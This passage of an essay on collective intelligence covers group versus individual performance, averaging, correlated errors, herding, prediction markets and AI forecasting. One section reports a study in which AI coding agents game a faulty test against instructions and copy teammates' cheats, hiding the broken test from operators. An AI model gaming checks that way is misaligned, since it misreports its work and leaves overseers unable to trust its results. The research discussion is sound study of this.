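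The researchers then picked 20 varied tasks and made an easy, a medium and a hard version of each. Of the 1,231 participants, 193 worked alone, 402 worked in 134 groups of three, and 636 worked in 106 groups of six. Two group sizes, 20 tasks and three levels of difficulty gave 120 conditions for comparing groups with individuals. Groups had a weak advantage in 93% of these conditions and a strong advantage in 26%. Compared with the best individual, they did from three times worse to 60% better.

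Groups did very well at unscrambling anagrams and at making words from a set of letters. They did badly at moral dilemmas, at judging which way a cloud of dots was moving, and at Whac-a-Mole. In typing and room assignment they beat the average individual but not the best one.

A task's broad type did not help much in predicting whether groups would have a strong advantage. Groups had a strong advantage at constructing words but not at writing advertisements, though both tasks involve generating ideas. Their strong advantage at recalling associations was the second largest on any task, but they had no strong advantage at recalling lists of words, which is also a memory task.

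Difficulty had no consistent effect either. In room assignment, the weak advantage of small groups grew with complexity, which supports the 2021 result rather than Nederhand and colleagues'. In Whac-a-Mole, both the weak and the strong advantage shrank with complexity. Whether six people did better than three also depended on the task, according to an article in Knowledge at Wharton, so Laughlin's limit of three is not a general rule.

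Hu and colleagues then tested whether a task's features could predict how much a group would gain. They fitted a statistical model to the first 15 tasks and used it to predict the results for the other five. For the strong advantage, the ratio of the group's score to the best individual's, the model's typical error was 0.28. A model based on a well-known older classification of tasks into types had an error of 0.37, no better than always guessing the average of the first 15 tasks. For the weak advantage, the errors were 0.58 for the first model and 0.77 for the second.

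In both cases, predictions based on the features had about 43% less squared error than predictions based on the types, but the feature-based predictions were still rough. If the model predicted that a group would match its best member, the group might easily do 30% better or worse.

The researchers estimated each feature's importance by scrambling its values and measuring how much worse the predictions became. Checkability mattered most, accounting for about 20% of the model's error for strong advantage and 15% for weak advantage. Creativity came second, with just over 10% for each. Both raised the predicted advantage. Divisibility came third for strong advantage, with about 5%, and also raised it. Uncertainty about whether a solution would work came third for weak advantage, and lowered it. Hu and colleagues cite a review of 21 studies on the disputed general factor of group ability. It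 found such an ability only for "well-structured" tasks, which fits the importance of checkability.

Comparing word construction with advertisement writing shows how the features might work together. Both tasks call for creativity, but anyone can verify that a word is valid English, whereas it is hard to predict which advertisement people will click on. Members of a group constructing words can therefore each add as many as they can to the list. Hu and colleagues suggest that groups writing advertisements get stuck discussing whether an advertisement is appealing. Hu told Knowledge at Wharton that we often expect groups to do best on ambiguous problems because they bring together different perspectives, but that this is inefficient and can lead to conflict.

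### Whether checkability is the cause

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Hu and colleagues assigned people to tasks at random, but they note that they did not vary how checkable a task was while keeping the rest of it the same. Constructing words is also easy to do in parallel, and every extra word adds to the score, whereas a group writing an advertisement usually has to settle on one. Any of these differences could explain some of the gap.

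Another possibility is that groups do produce better advertisements, but the scores don't show it. If good advertisements are hard to recognize, scorers will also make mistakes, which make any real advantage look smaller and less certain. This matters for the capability profile of AI because a task on which groups seem to gain little could be one where extra thinking doesn't help, or one where it helps but the improvement is hard to measure.

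The model also had only 15 tasks to learn from but 24 features, plus their combinations, so several different explanations could fit the results about equally well. The researchers checked how certain their comparison was by repeatedly resampling the results for the five held-out tasks. This doesn't measure how well the model would do on five different tasks, which we would need to know to use it on new ones.

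The ranking of the features is also less clear than it looks. Because many features overlapped, the researchers combined seven into a single measure of checkability and scrambled them together, while divisibility was only one feature. Scrambling seven features probably does more damage than scrambling one, so the gap between checkability and divisibility may partly result from the method.

Creativity's high rank depends on comparing groups with the best individual. The groups that categorised foods did 1.6 times as well as the best individual, but they would probably have done worse than the pooled lists of people working apart, as brainstorming groups do. The same may be true of constructing words, since even the best groups in the whole experiment were only 60% ahead of the best individual. If groups had been compared with pooled lists, creativity might well have predicted a disadvantage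 for them. That would be a reason for people to work separately, not a sign that extra capacity doesn't help.

Researchers could test the effect of checkability directly by giving the same task to two sets of groups and letting only one set check its answers. For example, groups could construct words in an unfamiliar language, with or without a dictionary. If checkability is the cause, the groups without a dictionary should lose most of their advantage over individuals. The study of rule induction comes closest to this test, because it compared a checkable and an uncheckable part of the same problem. Together, that study and the arithmetic of social decision schemes give a better reason to think checkability is a cause than the ranking of features does.

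The evidence on divisibility is thinner, partly because of the tasks psychologists use. Hu and colleagues note that laboratory tasks are short, self-contained and require little training. Teams in organisations often do specialised work on projects that last for months or years. Dividing up a ten-minute task gains little, since explaining the plan may take as long as carrying it out. But nobody could design an airliner alone, however much time they had to think. Short experiments therefore probably understate how much groups gain from divisible work.

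Dividing the work also creates a need for checking. Suppose ten programmers each write one part of a program, each part has a 90% chance of being right, and the program works only if all ten are. It will work just 35% of the time, which is the same problem as in Steiner's conjunctive tasks. Now suppose the programmers can test each part separately, and a second person, who also has a 90% chance of getting it right, rewrites any part that fails. Each part will then be right 99% of the time, and the program will work 90% of the time. If they can test only the finished program, they can tell that it is broken but not which part to rewrite.

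## Averaging, correlated errors and herding

When a crowd guesses an ox's weight by looking at it, someone with a good guess cannot prove to the others that it is good, so the group cannot recognize and adopt the best answer as it can with anagrams and code-breaking. The group can still do well by averaging its guesses, because some people guess too high and others too low.

In the classic example, about 800 people in a competition at an English fair guessed the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton analysed their guesses in 1907. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the true weight (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, 2019). The mean was one pound short (PsyPost, *Smaller groups exhibit more accurate decision-making*, 2014).

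Part of this success is arithmetic. For any set of guesses, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 80, 90, 120 and 130. Their squared errors average 450, and their guesses have a variance of 425 around the mean of 105. The squared error of the mean is therefore 450 − 425 = 25.

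The squared error of a crowd's mean estimate is never greater than the average squared error of its members, because the difference is the variance of their estimates, which cannot be negative. Becker (2018) points out in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that this holds even if the members copied one another. A crowd that estimates a number therefore gets a weak advantage almost automatically, so finding one tells us little about the task. It is more useful to know how quickly the error shrinks as the crowd grows.

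### Majority votes

People can't average their answers to a yes-or-no question, but they can vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when larger juries are better. Suppose each juror has the same chance of reaching the right verdict, the jurors judge independently, and the majority decides. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of 11 is right 75% of the time and a jury of 101 is right 98% of the time. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, the juries are right 25% and 2% of the time. The same effect made larger groups worse in the earlier example, where each person had a 30% chance of knowing the answer and the majority decided.

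A group's accuracy depends on the independence of its members' errors as well as on their competence. Suppose the evidence is fair in 70% of trials, and each juror then has a 75% chance of being right. In the other 30% the evidence is misleading, and each juror has a 25% chance of being right. Each juror is right 60% of the time overall. A large jury that votes by majority will be right in nearly all the fair trials and wrong in nearly all the misleading ones, so adding jurors cannot raise its accuracy above about 70%.

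### The ceiling on averaging

Averages have a similar limit. Suppose that each judge's error has variance s², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances, each s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

s²/n + rs²(n − 1)/n = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r stays the same. The variance can therefore never fall below rs².

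We can express this as the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate. The mean of m independent judgments has variance s²/m, so n correlated judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.3, ten judges are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise this above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

| Correlation between two judges' errors | What 10 judges are worth | What 100 judges are worth | The most any number is worth |
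|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Better judges would still help, because if everyone had better evidence, s² would be smaller and a crowd of any size would do better.

Extra judges never make an average worse in this formula, but they can make a vote worse. PsyPost describes a model by Albert Kao and Iain Couzin, biologists at Princeton, in which animals choose between two sources of food. Some information reaches every animal and some reaches only a few. Accuracy was highest in groups of 5 to 20 animals and declined in larger groups, where the information every animal had outweighed the rest.

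A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a shared clue is right 70% of the time, and each person also has a private clue that is right 80% of the time. Each person has a 60% chance of following the shared clue and otherwise follows their own. One person is then right 74% of the time, and three people voting are right 76% of the time. In a crowd of hundreds, about 60% of people follow the shared clue, so the majority almost always votes with it and is right only about 70% of the time. A small group sometimes gets the right answer when the shared clue is wrong, because most of its members happened to follow their own clues.

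### Shared bias

Averaging also cannot remove a bias that everyone shares. If people guess too low by b on average, the expected squared error of their mean is b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n), and adding people does not reduce b².

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. The ordinary mean of the students' first guesses was too high on all six questions. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so keeps a few huge ones from dominating, was too low on all six, by between 12% and 55%. For example, Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometre, while the ordinary mean was 2,644 and the geometric mean was 132.

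The ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's guess in only 21% of cases, compared with 77% for the geometric mean. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because a few enormous guesses make the average squared error larger than the squared error of the mean. Most people's squared errors were smaller than both. So the "weak advantage" that arithmetic guarantees may not help someone who wants a good answer.

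A bias that is the same on every question is easier to correct than errors that are merely correlated. If students usually guess a third too low, a researcher can multiply their average by 1.5. If a crowd guesses too high on some questions and too low on others, the researcher can't tell which way to adjust its average before learning the answer.

### How crowds do across many subjects

Galton's ox is a single question, and people tend to retell the crowd's successes. To get a broader sample, Simoiu and colleagues had about 1,700 American online workers answer up to 1,000 questions in 50 subjects, including the dates of paintings, dog breeds, product prices and the results of future events. They took the median as the crowd's answer to numerical questions and the most popular choice as its answer to multiple-choice questions.

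On a typical numerical question, the crowd was more accurate than 66% of its members, and on a typical multiple-choice question, 60%. Its rank varied widely, from below the 50th percentile to above the 95th. The multiple-choice figure somewhat understates the crowd's performance, because a crowd that picks the right answer ties with everyone who picked it.

When Simoiu and colleagues scored all 20 questions in a subject together, the crowd did much better, beating about 86% of people. The crowd is reasonably good on nearly every question, while most people who do well on one do badly on another.

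This gain was smaller in subjects where some people were reliably good. The crowd's rank rose by 32 percentile points when people estimated retail prices, which hardly anyone was consistently good at, but by only 13 when they estimated the populations of countries, where a few people consistently beat the crowd. Averaging is therefore a good substitute for an expert in subjects that have none, but a system that knew as much as the experts in a subject would beat the crowd there too.

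Kosinski and colleagues (2012) combined online workers' answers to Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which one chooses the missing piece of a pattern. The votes of 12 workers scored higher than 99% of the population. *The collective intelligence of random small crowds* (Vercammen, Ji and Burgman, 2019) repeated the experiment with 8,093 answers from 221 workers and found a smaller effect. Six votes on each puzzle produced a score about one standard deviation above the population average, or an IQ of 115, but groups needed about 20 votes to reach this level reliably.

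Fifty of the workers had completed all 60 puzzles, so Vercammen and colleagues could compare groups with their own members. Groups that voted did about as well as their best member, but did not do better at any size up to 24. This may be because only a few members can solve the hardest puzzles, and they can't explain their answers to the others in a vote. The test's maximum score could also have hidden some of the gains. An earlier study that gave the same test under ordinary conditions did find that the combined answers beat the best individual.

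### Herding

The discussion so far has assumed that people answer without knowing what others think. In practice they often do know, and they may copy one another. Herding occurs when people copy so much that their private information doesn't reach the group's answer.

Herding can happen even when everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants, one of which is better. Each person has a private hint that is right 60% of the time. They can see which restaurant the earlier diners chose, but not those diners' hints. If the first two choose the same one, the third should join them even if their own hint points to the other, because two hints outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing new from the third's choice, so the fourth should also follow, and so should everyone after. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third diner is in the same position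 as the first.

Economists call this an information cascade. Banerjee published a model of it in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In the restaurant example, if diners follow their own hint whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the crowd settles on the better restaurant with probability 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%. Adding more diners doesn't raise this probability. If 101 people had written down their hints and voted, they would have chosen the better restaurant 98% of the time, because the vote would have used every hint, whereas most diners' choices in a cascade don't reveal theirs.

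Simoiu and colleagues found an effect of this kind when they randomly assigned some participants to see the crowd's answer so far before giving their own. On multiple-choice questions, these crowds were right 67% of the time, compared with 72% when people saw no one else's answers. The drop came from cases where the first three people, who always answered without seeing anyone else's answer, happened to be inaccurate. Crowds that could see their own consensus did not recover from such a start. Showing people the three most recent answers, or the three most confident ones, made no clear difference.

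The result for numerical questions is less clear. When people could see the crowd's median, the crowd's percentile rank fell from 66 to 63, but its average relative error improved from 22% to 19%. I therefore put more weight on the drop in performance on multiple-choice questions.

### Does influence make estimates worse?

Lorenz and colleagues tested this with 144 students in twelve sessions of twelve. The students answered each question five times. On two of the questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, on two they saw the average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreement.

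When students saw others' estimates, their own converged, but the error of the group's average hardly changed. The estimates often clustered around a wrong value, so the truth lay nearer the edge of their range, and the students became more confident. Anyone who treats this agreement as evidence could be misled, because twelve similar answers look like strong support even when they mostly reflect one another.

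The arithmetic of averages also implies that the students benefited, because the average individual error must fall if the variance falls and the collective error stays the same. Becker reports that Farrell's 2011 reanalysis of the data confirmed this. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015), in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, were surprised that the group estimates had not also improved, because earlier experiments had found that people became more accurate after seeing statistics or arguments from their group.

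Becker, Brackbill and Centola ran a larger experiment, published in 2017 and included in Becker's dissertation. They recruited 1,360 people online and put most of them into networks of 40. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food, saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to, and revised their answer twice. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of connections, while one person in each centralised network had far more than the others.

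In the 13 decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, but accuracy improved. The average individual's error fell by 23% and the error of the group's mean by 10%. People in the control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

The mean improved because people whose first guess was better tended to change it less. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 100, 130 and 160. Each sees the average of the other two. If all of them move halfway towards it, their mean stays at 130. If the first person moves only a tenth of the way, the mean falls to 124. People who resist influence pull the others towards them, which helps as long as they tend to be more accurate.

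In the centralised networks, the group improved if the central person's guess lay on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, and otherwise it got worse. Improvement is not guaranteed in decentralised networks either. In a later experiment on financial forecasts, Becker found that individuals became more accurate, but the group's mean did not measurably improve.

### When influence helps

Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, argued from a mathematical model that whether social influence helps or harms a crowd depends on how accurate and diverse the crowd was to begin with. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, found support for a related idea in data from four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker, with 2,885 participants in total.

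Whether it helps to give a few people more influence depends on the shape of the group's first guesses. If the guesses are spread fairly evenly around the truth, a plain average is hard to beat, and giving a few people more influence makes it worse. If there is a long tail of huge guesses, as there was for Swiss population density, the plain average is so bad that giving extra weight to almost anyone improves it. In the reanalysis, groups were more likely to improve after interacting when their first guesses had a long tail.

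However, the comparison is with the ordinary mean. A median or geometric mean also limits the effect of huge guesses, without any discussion. On these questions, some of the benefit of influence may therefore come from making up for a poor way of combining answers.

Social influence is most dangerous when the crowd shares a bias. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, note that people then converge on the most common values, which are wrong. They propose giving more weight to people who resist influence, a method that relies on the same tendency Becker and colleagues observed.

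All these experiments let people see one another's numbers but not their reasons. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then had them discuss their answers in small groups. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual guesses. The ceiling on averaging would lead us to expect this kind of result, since the average of a few better estimates can be more accurate than the average of any number of guesses that share the same errors.

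A later study by some of the same researchers looked at what the groups were doing. Stafford explains in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* that groups did better if they broke the question into parts, such as by estimating how many storeys tall the Eiffel Tower is and how high a storey is. In one experiment, 30 groups of four watched a video telling them to do this, and 30 other groups watched one telling them to share their numbers. The groups told to break the question down made modestly smaller errors. When people used the method on their own and the researchers averaged their answers, the gain was smaller.

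Nobody in the group can check the height of the tower, but members can probably tell whether three metres is a reasonable height for a storey. Breaking the question into parts lets them divide the work and check some of the answer, so the group can use its members' knowledge in ways that averaging doesn't allow.

### What only one member knows

Discussion can also fail to bring out what members know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a test of this, now called a hidden profile. The group has to choose the best of several options, and each member receives only some of the facts. Each member's facts point to the wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling all the facts.

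Groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows, partly because more people can mention it. If each member of a three-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the Lorge and Solomon formula gives a 66% chance that a fact known to all three comes up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Adding people raises the chance for a fact everyone knows, to 88% in a group of six, but leaves the chance for a fact only one person knows at 30%.

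Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a task of this type. Each group used text chat to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten ratings. All three members saw four of them, and each member saw two more that nobody else saw. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's set of ratings pointed to a different candidate.

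Of the 46 groups that worked without help, 15 (33%) chose the best candidate unanimously, about as many as if each group had picked one at random. On average, they mentioned only 1.7 of the six private ratings for that candidate. In the other groups, an AI model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned early agreement, but could not see the ratings. Those groups succeeded 57% of the time, whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

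Some of this improvement may have come from agreement alone. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the AI model were much more likely to vote unanimously. But when the model wrote to the whole group, members also mentioned more of the private ratings, 2.3 on average.

Anyone with all thirty ratings could solve the task by counting. The groups failed because of how the experimenters divided the information, so their failure is poor evidence about whether extra thinking would help. A single AI system that can read everything avoids this problem, but groups of AI agents with split information may not, as a later section discusses.

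### Shared mistakes among AI models

AI developers can run many copies of a model, or several different models, and combine their answers. How much this helps depends on how often the copies or models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set, of 349 models and 12,032 questions with more options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

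Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, combining several of the best models will protect less and less against error as the models improve.

Some of this agreement may arise because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People would also agree more than chance predicts for this reason, but Kim and colleagues did not test people. If the answer key is wrong on some questions, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. The models tested are also old by now.

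Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. The errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula above, any number of such models would be worth at most about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because they compared every model with the same human ratings, so any mistake in those ratings would look like an error that all the models shared.

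Correlated errors also make models worse at catching each other's mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues left open whether copies of one model can get the benefits of diversity. Copies presumably share even more errors than different models do.

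### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that can see one another's work may also herd. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, that tested whether agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

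Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When a second AI model reviewed the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid suggests two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. One sentence telling lone agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats.

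In a larger test, Vaid connected agents in 12 networks of 256 and made one agent in each network cheat in every round. Submissions had no labels, and each agent saw the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Many agents could work out for themselves that the test was wrong, and the operator would have learned this from an honest failure or a report. Once they copied the cheat, that information no longer reached anyone, as happens in a cascade. An operator could therefore learn less from a team that shares its work than from one agent working alone.

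The effect has limits. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating did not last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem. It lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not.

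When the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, a message from an honest agent naming the faulty test reduced cheating to 20%. Once the record showed that it had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning.

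## Markets, forecasting teams and the limit set by chance

People forecasting an election, like those guessing the ox's weight, can't prove to one another who is right. A prediction market addresses this by having people bet on the outcome. Traders can see what others think, as in the herding experiments, but they lose money if they copy a mistake.

A typical prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 60 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance will buy it, because they expect it to pay 70 cents on average. Someone else pays 40 cents for the opposite contract, and the exchange holds the dollar until the result is known. As buyers take the cheapest offers, the price rises, and at 70 cents this trader has no reason to buy more. The price settles where the money from people who think it is too low balances the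 money from people who think it is too high. This is why people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% probability.

The market price gives more weight to people who bet more. Over time it should favour people with good judgement, because they win money to bet with and bad forecasters lose theirs. The price is not exactly a probability, though. If savings accounts pay 4%, a contract certain to pay $1 in a year is worth only about 96 cents today.

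### The Brier score and its floor

Researchers often compare markets with other forecasters using the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

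Even an ideal forecaster can't expect a score of zero. Suppose that an event has a 0.7 chance given all the available information. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. No other forecast has a lower expected score. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22. In general, if the chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

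q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is the floor set by chance, and the second is the square of the forecaster's own error. A forecaster who is ten percentage points off on every question scores only 0.01 worse per question than the floor. Good forecasters can therefore have very similar scores even if they disagree quite a lot.

New information lowers the floor. Suppose the question is whether a minister will resign this month, and a forecaster can find out whether the party leader has privately asked for the resignation. There is an even chance that the leader has. The probability of resignation is 0.95 if so and 0.45 if not, which averages to 0.7, as before. The expected score of a forecaster who knows whether the leader asked is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.15. Perfect reasoning about the old evidence would improve the expected score of a 0.6 forecast by 0.01,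 and learning this fact would improve it by a further 0.06.

More thinking can therefore improve a forecast by bringing it closer to what the evidence supports, or by finding more evidence, including unnoticed implications of known facts. The first gain has a limit. Nobody can calculate how large the second could be, because we see only whether an event happened, not how likely it was.

The floor also depends on the kind of question. Scott Alexander points out in his Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that even the easiest sports question, whether the best team in a league will beat the worst, might be 90-10, while an easy geopolitical question might be 99-1 or more. Those odds give floors of 0.09 and 0.0099. It is easy to misjudge the limit, as Alexander found that forecasters on geopolitical questions had already removed three times as much uncertainty as a simple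 estimate based on sports implied was possible.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence on what makes people better forecasters comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it. The researchers randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to different conditions and asked them to estimate the probabilities of events such as elections and military clashes.

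Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a year. Forecasters who worked in teams were 23% more accurate than those who worked alone. The researchers also grouped the most accurate 2% of each year's forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into teams. These teams beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%. That lead came partly from ability and partly from working with other able people, and the comparison with markets doesn't separate the two.

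Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 events either by trading in a market or by stating probabilities in polls, alone or in teams. The market's prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then moved the average away from 50%.

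Moving the average away from 50% makes sense when people hold different information. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds a different clue that raises their estimate to 70%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone with both clues would have odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. The average of the two estimates is still 70%, because neither person knows about the other's clue. If both had found the same clue, 70% would be right, so the size of the adjustment depends on how much information people share.

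The traders in this experiment used play money, and real money might have improved the market. Another difficulty was that the traders and the people polled were different people. Dana and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed this difficulty by asking traders to state a probability each time they made a trade. The stated probabilities, suitably combined, were at least as accurate as the prices, and the two together were more accurate than the prices alone. The traders must therefore have had information that the prices did not fully reflect.

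Satopää and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used the tournament's data to work out why training, teamwork and selection improved forecasts. Their model divides differences in accuracy into three parts. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to whether the event happens, as when someone answers the same question differently on a bad day. Information is variation that is related to whether the event happens. Noise reduction was an important part of why all three methods helped. It accounted for roughly half of the superforecasters' advantage, while less bias and more information accounted for about a quarter each.

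An AI system can use extra capacity to remove independent noise more easily than to reduce bias or gain information, because it can average any number of forecasts. Once the noise is gone, further improvement has to come from the other two.

### When 160 teams gained little

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which many researchers worked from the same limited evidence. They received data on about 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. They tried to predict six outcomes when the child was fifteen, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers withheld some outcomes to test the predictions.

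The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used complex machine learning. The best predictions explained about 20% of the variation between families in grades and material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables that the organisers had chosen in advance. Different teams also made similar errors, which depended more on the family than on the method.

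By the Lorge and Solomon formula, 160 attempts should be more than enough to find a good method if a fair share of teams could discover it. Even the best attempt was poor, which suggests that the data held little more that the methods of 2020 could use. This doesn't show that children's lives are mostly chance, because the surveys stopped six years before the outcomes, and a few thousand families is a small sample for finding subtle patterns among thousands of variables. Richer data might lower the floor, as in the example of the minister.

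### Where market prices go wrong

A market's forecast error can stay above the minimum set by chance even when some people know better, because correcting the price may not be worth their while. Suppose a contract sells for 60 cents and is worth 70, but only 200 are on offer at that price. Someone who buys them all expects to make $20, which doesn't pay for a day's research. In a thinly traded market, the price may just be what the last buyer paid.

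Markets also tend to overprice unlikely events, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, studied more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, an American exchange. Prices were informative and became more accurate as the closing time approached, but people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Buyers of 5-cent contracts would lose about that much if the contracts paid out 2% of the time. An error of that size adds only 0.0009 to the Brier score, so a market's score can be almost as good as possible even when buyers of unlikely contracts lose most of their money.

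Someone may also trade to move the price. In the last two weeks of the 2012 American presidential campaign, a single trader placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney on the exchange Intrade and lost nearly $4 million, according to Rothschild and Sethi's *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*. The trader may have wanted to make Romney look competitive, or may just have been wrong. Manipulation is expensive because other traders can profit by betting against it, but a thin market may have few such traders.

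Herding is also a risk, because traders who see a price rise may assume that someone knows something and buy. Unlike the diners in a cascade, a trader with contrary information can make money by acting on it, which should limit the damage if the trader has enough money and confidence.

Despite these problems, prices are hard to beat. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 3,175 resolved questions from four platforms, including Polymarket, where people bet real money, and Metaculus, which combines forecasts without trading. The platforms' probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.0767. Those from ten days earlier scored 0.0843, so ten days of news cut the error by 9%. Both scores are low partly because many of the questions were easy. Half of the questions in the larger set Dominus studied had a probability within 0.05 of 0 or 1.

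### AI systems against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have memorised the answers. Half the questions come from forecasting platforms ("market questions"), and the rest come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics ("dataset questions"). The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). A year earlier, no model had beaten the median forecast of the general public.

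Using a simple extrapolation, the Forecasting Research Institute had projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a wide margin of error. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for news and then combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead on a preliminary leaderboard.

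The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, so the institute had to compare scores on different questions by adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Good Judgment, which grew out of Tetlock's project, sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection seems fair. If teamwork improved people's forecasts in the tournament, the forecasts of people working alone don't show the best that people can do. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

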